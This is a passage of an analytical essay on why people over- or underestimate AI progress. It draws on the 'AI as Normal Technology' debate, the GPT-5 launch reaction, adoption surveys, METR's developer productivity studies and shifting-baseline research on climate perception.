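Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton have the most developed account of why the effects of AI should come slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (the decision to use a product). Diffusion, in the summary by Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, means the changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption. Each needs its own kind of evidence, as Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, set out:

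| Stage | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Confusing the rows leads to mistakes in both directions. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, a first-row result. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is very weak evidence of an ability to practise law, although many people took it as news about the legal profession. The exam, they argue, emphasises subject knowledge and neglects skills that are harder to test.

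They expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, computing and the internet. A product has to be reliable as well as capable, users need time to learn it, and the largest gains often require a firm to reorganise. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, which required changes to organisations and business models. Some barriers have nothing to do with technology. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

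Their example from AI is that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours because most people used it infrequently. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, objects that they choose their relative measures to suit the argument. It adds that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one.

In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, expect profound effects and deny being sceptics, so "normal" does not mean mundane here. The word also doesn't imply slow progress in capabilities, since they expect effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

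They cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicting AI up to 2026 as an example of how far the two can diverge. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded.

This view depends on whether better AI could remove the barriers to its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could not, because many barriers lie outside the AI system, in regulation and institutions. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves, which in September 2025 they considered nowhere close. Fourteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. That is well short of AI improving itself unaided, but it casts some doubt on their assumption that self-improvement is nowhere close.

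### Why they say AGI is not a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning in another essay in the newsletter, which compares AGI with the first nuclear weapon. The bomb was a milestone because nobody could doubt that it had worked and it changed the world immediately. They expect AGI to have neither property, because no capability threshold has special significance, so there is no equivalent of the explosion, and any economic effect would have to wait for products, training and reorganisation.

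They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. Companies define AGI by what a system can do but care about it because of its presumed effects, which depend on the setting in which people use the system.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 supports the first half of the comparison, since even OpenAI's president left people to decide whether it was AGI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people had good reason to be unimpressed by the AGI label. But they would be wrong to infer that the system was no better than the last one, as many people did with GPT-5 a year earlier.

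### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. As Read recalls in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, GPT-5 had long been rumoured to be the model that would reach AGI or come close. Altman called it "very A.G.I.-like" at the press briefing. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published the same day as the release, judged it more of an incremental update than a breakthrough.

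Many users were bored or annoyed. Some missed the warmer personality of the older GPT-4o, and a few described losing a companion. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning, and the launch had bugs. These are fair complaints about a product, but they aren't evidence of how fast AI was improving.

Journalists and commentators went further. New Scientist reported that progress seemed to be slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compared a model's initial training to building a car and its later training to souping it up. He argued that initial training had stopped producing large improvements and that the industry had turned to later training, which raised benchmark scores without the old leaps in practical ability. Karpf wrote in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* that the most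 noteworthy thing about the public reaction was that GPT-5 "blew no one's mind". Two days after GPT-5 launched, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* answers that people had compared the wrong things. They compared GPT-4 with much older technology when it came out, but GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old. New Scientist's reporter cited two benchmarks to support his claim that the improvement had shrunk. On one of them, a coding test called HumanEval, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 couldn't have repeated GPT-4's 67-point gain, because only 33 points were left.

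METR's time horizon has no such ceiling. The horizons and release gaps below come from Obsolete, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Step | 50% time horizon | Growth | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 33-fold | 34 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 27-fold | 29 | 6.1 |

Obsolete concedes a "relative slowdown" because the second multiple is smaller. But GPT-5 arrived five months sooner, so the horizon grew slightly faster per month. The estimates are too rough for this small difference to matter, and they show no sign of a slowdown.

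As far as these measures can show, rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers did not end in August 2025. Over the following year, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at close to its usual pace, and even the bottom of METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice GPT-5's time horizon. Newport's doubt about practical ability is harder to dismiss, because both measures are weighted towards tasks with checkable answers.

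Much of the progress that people expected from GPT-5 had already come out under other names, so anyone who waited for GPT-5 missed most of it. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced its second generation of reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5*, thought that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

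The episode partly supports both views. People who had expected AGI in August 2025 were right to lower their estimates, but some lowered them too far. Obsolete's explanation, that people judged GPT-5 against the models they had just been using, is also the first step of the habituation argument.

Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after GPT-5 launched, and Read thought events were increasingly confirming its thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the paper, warned that anyone who had moved towards their view because of GPT-5 might not have understood it, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. For the same reason, they said, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. They also asked how good anyone's evidence could have been if one product update had changed their mind about the future of AI.

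They even considered GPT-5 to have achieved its purpose. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 switched between models automatically, which led many more people to use reasoning models.

### How much firms use AI

Slow adoption is the best evidence for the view that hype fades and estimates become more accurate. Altman said in February 2026, according to the Deccan Herald, that "Looking at what's possible, it does feel sort of surprisingly slow". The same article cites a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 80% of firms reported that AI had no impact on their productivity or employment.

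The surveys ask different questions, which makes them easy to misread. The table includes results from the US Census Bureau, the consulting firm McKinsey, and the accounting firm PwC, whose survey Business Standard reported in August 2026.

| Survey | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census | Mid-2024 | Firms using AI to produce goods and services | 5.1% |
| US Census | November 2025 | Firms using AI | About 18% |
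| US Census | July 2026 | Same question as in November 2025 | 22% |
| Gallup | Late 2025 | Employees who said their workplace had integrated AI | 38% |
| PwC | Latest as of August 2026 | Workers using generative AI daily | 14% |
| McKinsey | August 2026 | Firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents | 40% |
| McKinsey | August 2026 | Firms reporting any effect on operating profit | 37% |
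| Gartner (2026) | October 2026 | Organisations that had deployed AI agents | 17% |

The first Census figure isn't directly comparable with the next two, because a firm that used AI only for its accounts might not have counted that as using it to produce goods and services. From November 2025 to July 2026, the share of US firms using AI rose by about half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of them would be using it by early 2031. That would be fairly quick for a general-purpose technology, but very slow compared with a time horizon that doubles every few months.

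People have declared a plateau in AI adoption too early before. The Economist noted in 2024 that the Census figure had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%. The Deccan Herald concluded that adoption had "plateaued" because Gallup's figure hardly moved in one quarter, but the Census figure then rose over the following months.

McKinsey's results show most clearly how use can grow faster than profit. The share of large firms scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This is disappointing for anyone who expected quick returns, but the second figure counts firms, so it wouldn't change if the firms that already benefited began to benefit five times as much. Competition can also lead firms to pass gains on to customers before those gains appear in anyone's profits.

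Gartner expects organisations to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. It also reports that concern about generative AI has moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. People who hold those concerns have lowered their estimate of AI's usefulness rather than its capability, and on this evidence they were probably right to.

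### What adoption reveals about capability

Low adoption is some evidence that AI can't do the work, since firms have good reason to buy a cheap system that reliably does an expensive job. But the evidence is weak when firms would be slow to adopt even a capable system. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can do a certain office job. If it can't, there is a 90% chance that adoption is low after two years, and if it can, the chance is still 70%, because of procurement, training and habit. With these invented numbers, low adoption should raise the observer's confidence that AI can't do the job from 50% to only about 56%. Continued low adoption is stronger evidence as the years pass, because these delays become less likely to explain it.

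Adoption can also affect capability directly. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, slow adoption would eventually slow AI progress. The measures of general capability showed no slowdown in the year after GPT-5, though progress on work that is hard to check may depend more on real-world experience.

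The Business Standard column says that AI "is over-promising and has under-arrived", and that for most people a much more powerful model makes no discernible difference. Both claims are about use, and the columnist grants that AI has begun to solve mathematics problems that had puzzled leading academics for years. A reader who remembers only "under-arrived" could easily conclude that the systems are weak.

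People can draw the wrong lesson from a failed prediction about AI, as they can in the case of radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades, and his remark has become a standard example of AI hype. But according to Narayanan, this growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI. Hinton was wrong about the jobs, but it would also be a mistake to conclude from the continued demand for radiologists that AI is bad at reading scans.

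## The view that people misjudge AI because of the systems they know

On this view, people misjudge AI because of which product they use and which tasks they give it, and how long they have used it hardly matters. In spring 2026, for example, two people could both say they used ChatGPT and mean systems about two years apart. One talked to it in voice mode on a phone, while the other paid for OpenAI's strongest programming agent. If the first thought AI was feeble and the second was alarmed by it, the difference between the systems could explain their reactions without either person being jaded or disillusioned.

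### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher on OpenAI's founding team who later directed AI at Tesla, argued in April 2026 that people's views of what AI could do were diverging. One of his two reasons was that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in 2025 and based their opinion of AI on it. They laughed at its invented facts and shared videos of voice mode mishandling questions such as whether to drive or walk to the car wash. The mistakes were real, but they came from free or outdated models and were weak evidence of what the agents that programmers were paying for in 2026 could do.

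Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reports that the voice mode gives April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. He takes it to be a model from the era of GPT-4o. He thinks many people don't realize this, because an AI you can talk to feels like it should be the smartest one. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, a model two years behind the frontier would have about an eleventh of the frontier's time horizon.

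Karpathy's other reason applies even to people who pay for the best model. He thinks recent gains have been largest in technical work, partly because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so each attempt has to be scored. A computer can score code by running tests on it, but nobody has an equivalent test for a good letter of condolence. Karpathy adds that businesses pay more for programming than for everyday advice, so AI companies assign more staff to it.

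Someone can therefore spend $200 a month on a frontier model, ask it for recipes and travel tips, and see little change from the year before, while a programmer with the same subscription may see it finish work that would normally take days. Willison quotes Karpathy's conclusion that voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions" while the best paid agent spends an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base.

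Many people didn't use a better model even when they could switch to it with one click. Altman said in August 2025 that before GPT-5, only about 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day.

"Programming" may be too broad a category for the second half of the argument, though. OpenAI found that its agents, working without help, completed 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, 35% of jobs launching one, and only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Two researchers at the same company using the same agents could disagree about how good the agents are because they had been working on different tasks.

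Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have internal models more powerful than anything they sell, so even programmers with the most expensive subscriptions don't have access to the best systems. If the systems people know determine what they believe, employees of those companies should have the highest estimates of AI's capabilities, followed by paying programmers and then everyone else.

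### From one product to all of AI

Using a weak product gives people a wrong idea of AI in general only if they generalise from it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people do generalise, expecting an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. This is a sensible assumption about humans, since somebody who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus. With AI, it could make people think less of a model's programming because it gave a silly answer about a car wash. It can also raise estimates, if people hear that a model has solved a famous mathematics problem and trust it to book their flights. Participants in the study tended to overestimate the AI agents relative to themselves.

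Karpathy's story also suggests that silly mistakes lower people's opinion of AI more than other mistakes do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it, wrote a prompt and won 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

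The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and failures on hard ones (25 cents). Exploratory analyses gave weak evidence that errors on easy diagrams might matter more to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, the sort of people Karpathy had in mind. The experiment is a mild test of his idea, because a mistake in a three-box diagram is less ridiculous than the car wash answer.

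Under these rules, the best bid for someone who doesn't mind risk is the chance of success multiplied by 50 cents.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Best bid if the error rate stays the same | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People who had just seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid as though it would work about half the time. Some of them may have doubted their own prompts or disliked gambling, so their bids don't prove that they underrated the tool. But the bids suggest that a good demonstration changes people's expectations less than it should, and that access to a frontier model may not correct their beliefs by itself.

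People can also judge the same output differently. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person. About nine in ten correctly guessed which text was the AI's. Those who preferred the AI's text praised its clear logic, while those who preferred the human's complained that the AI's lacked a reasoning process. Some gave the AI's text credit for citing studies, which the AI had made up. Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceptions about AI influence the ratings. Their evidence is only suggestive, because people asked to justify a rating will naturally give reasons that fit it, and the study used only one pair of texts.

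### Where the views predict different things

Weak exposure and habituation can both explain why someone thinks AI is worse than it is, but they differ in what should happen when that person gets a better tool. The person's estimate should rise in either case. It should stay up if the cause was weak exposure, but fade as the new tool becomes ordinary if the cause was habituation.

Suppose a frontier model can do 80 out of 100 office tasks, and researchers give it to people who know only old free models. They ask each person how many of the 100 tasks it can do. With invented numbers, the three views might predict these answers:

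| | Before access | First week | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak exposure | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Habituation | 40 | 80 | 55 |
| Fading hype | 40 | 95 | 80 |

Habituation and fading hype both predict that people's ratings of AI will fall, so a fall alone doesn't show habituation. Researchers would also need to compare people's judgments with the AI's actual performance, so they would have to ask about tasks they can score, not just whether people like a tool or find it useful. They would also need a control group without access to the AI, and because real models improve, they would have to keep asking about the same model.

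### What happens when people get access

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this design. It compared engineers at a large software company who already used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, with engineers who didn't. Of the experienced users, 86% agreed that such tools were useful in their job, against 44% of the rest. That gap could exist only because people who expect to like a tool are more likely to try it, so the researchers randomly gave some of the newcomers access for three weeks and asked the others to keep working without it.

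After three weeks, agreement that AI coding tools are useful had risen from 2.93 to 3.51 on the survey's scale, and liking for them from 2.72 to 3.61. Trust didn't change significantly. Belief that the tools generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, narrowly missing statistical significance. The company's records of code changes, pull requests and working time showed no significant effect of access. The study had little chance of detecting some of these effects, and a quarter of each group didn't follow instructions. Still, people who got the tool came to think more highly of it, as the exposure view predicts. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the improvement would have faded.

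Later studies don't answer this any better. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over repeated sessions, people rated a chatbot as slightly more useful and followed slightly more of its advice. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people were initially more likely to recommend a chatbot than a control condition, by 0.86 standard deviations, but the gap shrank to 0.32 within two weeks. This looks like the fading that habituation predicts, but nobody asked participants what the chatbot could do. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) followed physicians who used a clinical assistant and found no change in how much time they thought it saved. The follow-up lasted five days, and only ten physicians completed all of them.

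The longest study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share using AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, and by the last survey participants seemed to trust AI-assisted work too much. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, 47.8% answered correctly, but confidence in the answers was 34.6 percentage points higher than that. Each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, some people left and others joined between surveys, and there was no control group.

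None of these studies both follows people for long enough and asks them questions about AI capability that have right answers, so they can't separate weak exposure from habituation. The evidence leans towards weak exposure, since using the tools mostly raised people's opinion of them, but rating a tool as "useful" is not the same as estimating what AI can do.

A survey by METR (2026) covers a longer period but relies on people's memories. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 2 times for March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3 times for March 2025. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. If daily use had dulled their impressions, long-term users should have reported smaller gains than newer ones. However, people who get little out of AI tend to stop using it, and only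 about 2% of those METR emailed replied, so the survey may have reached mostly enthusiasts.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The exposure view suggests trusting people who use strong tools at work every day. METR's best-known experiment challenges that idea. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large public software projects and had, on average, five years' experience with them.

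Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on that job. Because developers described the jobs before the toss, they couldn't choose easier work when they had AI. They completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, for $150 an hour. With AI allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier tools in early 2025. The researchers measured the effect as

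S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Converted to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results were:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

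The developers were slower with AI, but after months of doing jobs with and without it, they still believed it had made them faster. Their initial estimate was off by 43 minutes, and experience corrected it by only four.

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even at the bottom of that range the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have caused the slowdown, including the projects' size and high quality standards, and found evidence that five of them contributed. They stress that AI could well help in other settings, and that newer models might help in this one. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

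The developers misjudged how much the models helped them, but they may not have overrated what the models could do. A model might write a good function that its user could have written in less time than it took to explain what they wanted. The trial also doesn't establish why the developers misjudged their own time. One of its researchers, Nate Rush, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work "does not fully speak to" that question. Perhaps work with AI is more pleasant and people mistake this for speed. In Butler and colleagues' study, liking rose more than any other reported belief, while the activity records showed no significant change.

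In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant said that he kept jobs out of the study if they felt too important or daunting to do without AI. He also left out large open-ended jobs, where AI might have saved more time. He could believe that AI had been slowing him down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models, which needed far less guidance. He thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

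### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the original trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have changed how long either group took.

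METR considers these numbers unreliable because developers had begun to refuse to work without AI, which is relevant to habituation. Some wouldn't join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer did none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. The people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were therefore missing, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. A cut in pay to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from joining.

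*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing jobs and developers. The adjustment raised the estimated overall speed-up in METR's data from about 6% to 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

One developer told METR that working the old way felt like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Habituation made AI seem more valuable here, because the developer had come to see the pace with AI as normal and noticed losing the tool far more than having it. If that is common, asking people to give up AI for a week would reveal more about how they value it than asking how much it impresses them. METR tried a hypothetical version in a survey, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly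 because some respondents named more than their entire estimated pay.

Citing the original trial in autumn 2026 as proof that AI slows programmers down would itself be judging AI by an outdated product, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been superseded many times by then. The finding that people's sense of their own speed is unreliable may have held up better. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI. The experiment's estimate of 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and even the favourable end of that interval gives only 1.6. The survey came later than the experiment and involved different people, so some of the difference could be real.

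The survey suggests another reason, which is that AI can greatly speed up work that adds little value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days can truthfully report an enormous gain in speed, even if the dashboard hardly mattered to the project. When METR asked instead how much AI increased the value of people's work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

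METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about the earlier trial made them more accurate, though they may also have overcorrected or have work that suits AI less. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees reported working up to 12 times faster with the latest model in October 2026, according to Infobae. METR called the polls very weak evidence, and the company's measured pace of progress had roughly doubled. Both figures could be right, because one person's faster work may have to wait for somebody else's. But these employees had the strongest models in the world, so access alone evidently doesn't stop people from making generous estimates.

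### Asking a chatbot for 27 + 56

Programmers' work is hard to measure, so it would help to know whether people make the same mistake on simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants and 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, fixing a spelling mistake or summarising a short passage. A GPT-4o chatbot appeared below the answer box.

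In their first study, people who could choose whether to use the chatbot used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, had chosen AI for only 33%. On the easy versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. For five of the tasks, almost nobody said they would want AI, yet between 21% and 54% of people used it when it was available.

The second study compared the time people predicted AI would save with the time it actually saved. The researchers asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take and randomly assigned 1,001 to do them with or without AI.

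| Average seconds per task | Without AI | With AI | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 97.1 | 41.4 | 55.7 |
| Measured | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take them without AI, but they expected AI to save more than seven times as much time as it did. The actual saving was too small to be statistically significant. On the easy tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than dealing with the reply, so a stronger model in the same chat box wouldn't have removed most of the time spent using AI. People also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save, though by less.

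Yu and colleagues then tested whether use corrects the mistake. They had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two without, then let everyone choose whether to use it on the next two. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was faster for these easy tasks. Exposure in this experiment made people's beliefs less accurate and more favourable to AI, which neither the exposure view nor the habituation view would predict. However, the experiment lasted only a single session, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from it what months of use would do.

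### Underestimated use, overestimated savings

Yu and colleagues interpret the gap between 33% and 47% as people failing to realise how much they use AI. But they asked about preference, and somebody can prefer to do sums alone and still use a chatbot directly below the answer box. The stated preferences and the choices also came from different people. Despite these limitations, this is the best experimental evidence here that people underestimate their *use* of AI, and it fits normalisation well. Someone who pastes in every small question without thinking may no longer count it as using AI, much as few people would count looking up an address as using a search engine.

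People make the opposite mistake about time savings, which they overestimate. A person could tell a pollster that they rarely use AI and that it saves them a great deal of time, and be wrong on both points. So low reported use wouldn't show that people think AI is weak, and neither answer would show whether they understand how strong it is, such as what a frontier agent can do with a code base.

People can also miss uses that would help them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped, while 86% admitted that they weren't using AI tools to their full potential. These answers are compatible, because a person may be right that AI saves them little time on email and not know that it could do their quarterly analysis.

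Qi and Wang add a mathematical model of how such errors reduce a worker's output. The worker divides limited time among projects, and each project's chance of success depends on the AI's capability and the worker's effort. As the AI improves, workers who judge it correctly spend less effort on each project and complete more projects. Those who underrate it keep putting in unneeded effort, so they still gain from a better AI, but more slowly. Those who overrate it cut their effort too far, and over some range of capability their total output falls as the AI improves, because they reduce their checking faster than the AI's mistakes decline.

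## Whether people notice gradual and compounding change

The studies that followed AI users lasted six months at most, too short to show whether people lose track of change over years. Researchers outside AI have used weather, coloured dots and growing numbers to study two separate ideas. The first is the shifting baseline, a form of getting used to change in which people compare the present with recent experience and so miss how much has changed in total. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to extrapolate compounding growth as if it were closer to a straight line, which doesn't involve getting used to anything.

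### How long unusual weather stays worth mentioning

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people stop talking about unusual temperatures, such as a very cold winter week, when they recur. The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those containing weather words. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with that week's average in 1981–1990. Because some counties had warmed since then and others had cooled, and the change varied by season, they could check whether the same departure from the old average drew fewer weather tweets where people had already lived through several like it. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud and the number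 of Twitter users.

People did get used to it. At cold times of year, a week 3°C below the old average drew extra comment at first, but not in places that had seen such weeks for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although those estimates are rougher. The pattern fits a baseline made up of the weather from two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most:

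B = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

where T₂ is the temperature in the same week two years ago, and so on, and the weights w add up to 1.

A baseline like this can hide any amount of steady change. If temperatures rise by g degrees a year and the baseline is on average L years old, the weather seems g × L degrees too warm, however long the warming lasts. With g = 0.05 and L = 4, it would seem 0.2°C too warm after ten years and still 0.2°C after fifty, when the true rise would be 2.5°C. Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 simulations of the 21st century under high emissions. On average, 26% of years were cooler than people would expect by then.

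The same arithmetic works for AI if we count doublings instead of degrees. If time horizons double every four months, someone who always compares today's model with one from a year ago will see an eightfold improvement every time, or a 64-fold improvement with a two-year-old baseline. So if people judged AI by a baseline as old as the one for weather, its progress would look enormous. For progress to seem minor, they would need a baseline only a few months old. They may well have one, since many people use a chatbot every day but experience the weather for a given week of the year only once a year. However, we can't tell from tweets about the weather how fast people's baseline for software shifts.

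The study also measured what people tweeted about rather than what they knew. Nobody asked the Twitter users how cold it was or whether winters had changed. Someone who no longer tweets about mild Januaries may still remember that they used to be colder. The researchers did find that tweets on other subjects were more negative in weeks of extreme weather, even after five to ten years of exposure. This suggests that the weather still made people unhappy after they had stopped mentioning it.

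Moore and colleagues found that counties whose recent temperatures were unusual by the shifting baseline differed in how many residents believed in climate change, even after adjusting for total warming since the 1980s and for differences between states. This is the study's most relevant finding on underestimation because it suggests that a recent baseline can influence what people believe as well as what they mention. But the researchers call this analysis initial, and it is a simple comparison between counties, which differ in many other ways.

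### A lake that stopped freezing

How easily people notice a trend depends partly on how it is presented. In the 2025 paper *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trends equally strong in both kinds of graph.

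The 766 participants in the analysis then rated how much climate change had affected the town, on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who saw the lake's history gave an average rating of 7.5, and those who saw temperatures gave 6.6. The lake group even rated the change in temperature higher (7.3) than the temperature group did (6.6). In a later experiment with 235 people and records from five real lakes, the lake group again rated the impact higher, at 7.76 compared with 6.71.

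The researchers ran a second experiment, with about 390 people, to find the reason. They asked whether the data contained a sudden shift, and 73% of the lake group said yes, compared with 56% of the temperature group. The researchers had actually generated both sets of graphs with a steady rate of change. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the impact of climate change higher.

Liu and colleagues showed that the same illusion appears in a statistical model that estimates the most likely date of a change. When the model uses temperatures, a few warm winters can fit within ordinary variation around the average. Yes-or-no data don't allow for that variation, so a run of unfrozen winters looks like a lasting change. Emotion also played a part when the trend was unclear, since "did not freeze" affected people more than the same data labelled "above 29°F".

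The lake group wasn't necessarily more accurate. There is no correct score out of ten for how much climate change has affected an imaginary town, and most of that group were wrong about the sudden shift. Participants also saw all the winters at once, while residents would live through them one at a time.

People who use AI for work often get yes-or-no data, because the result is either usable or not. The table uses the earlier time-horizon formula to illustrate what this could look like. It covers one task that takes a skilled human four hours and another that takes ten minutes, with β set to 1 for simplicity and the horizon assumed to double every four months.

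| Month | Time horizon | Chance of success, four-hour task | Chance of success, ten-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 20% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 33% | 92% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 50% | 96% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 67% | 98% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 80% | 99% |

Someone who tries the four-hour task once with each new model might well get three failures followed by two successes. They could easily think AI wasn't improving until month 12, when they would notice the change and might think it had suddenly learned the job. Someone who only gives AI ten-minute tasks would see a few mistakes disappear. Both could misjudge the 16-fold growth in the horizon without being habituated to AI progress.

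Companies also release AI in named versions with launch dates, while climate change has no such markers. This should make AI progress easier to notice, at least when the steps between versions are large. But a company can divide the same progress into many small releases, as OpenAI did before GPT-5.

### Blue dots and rising standards

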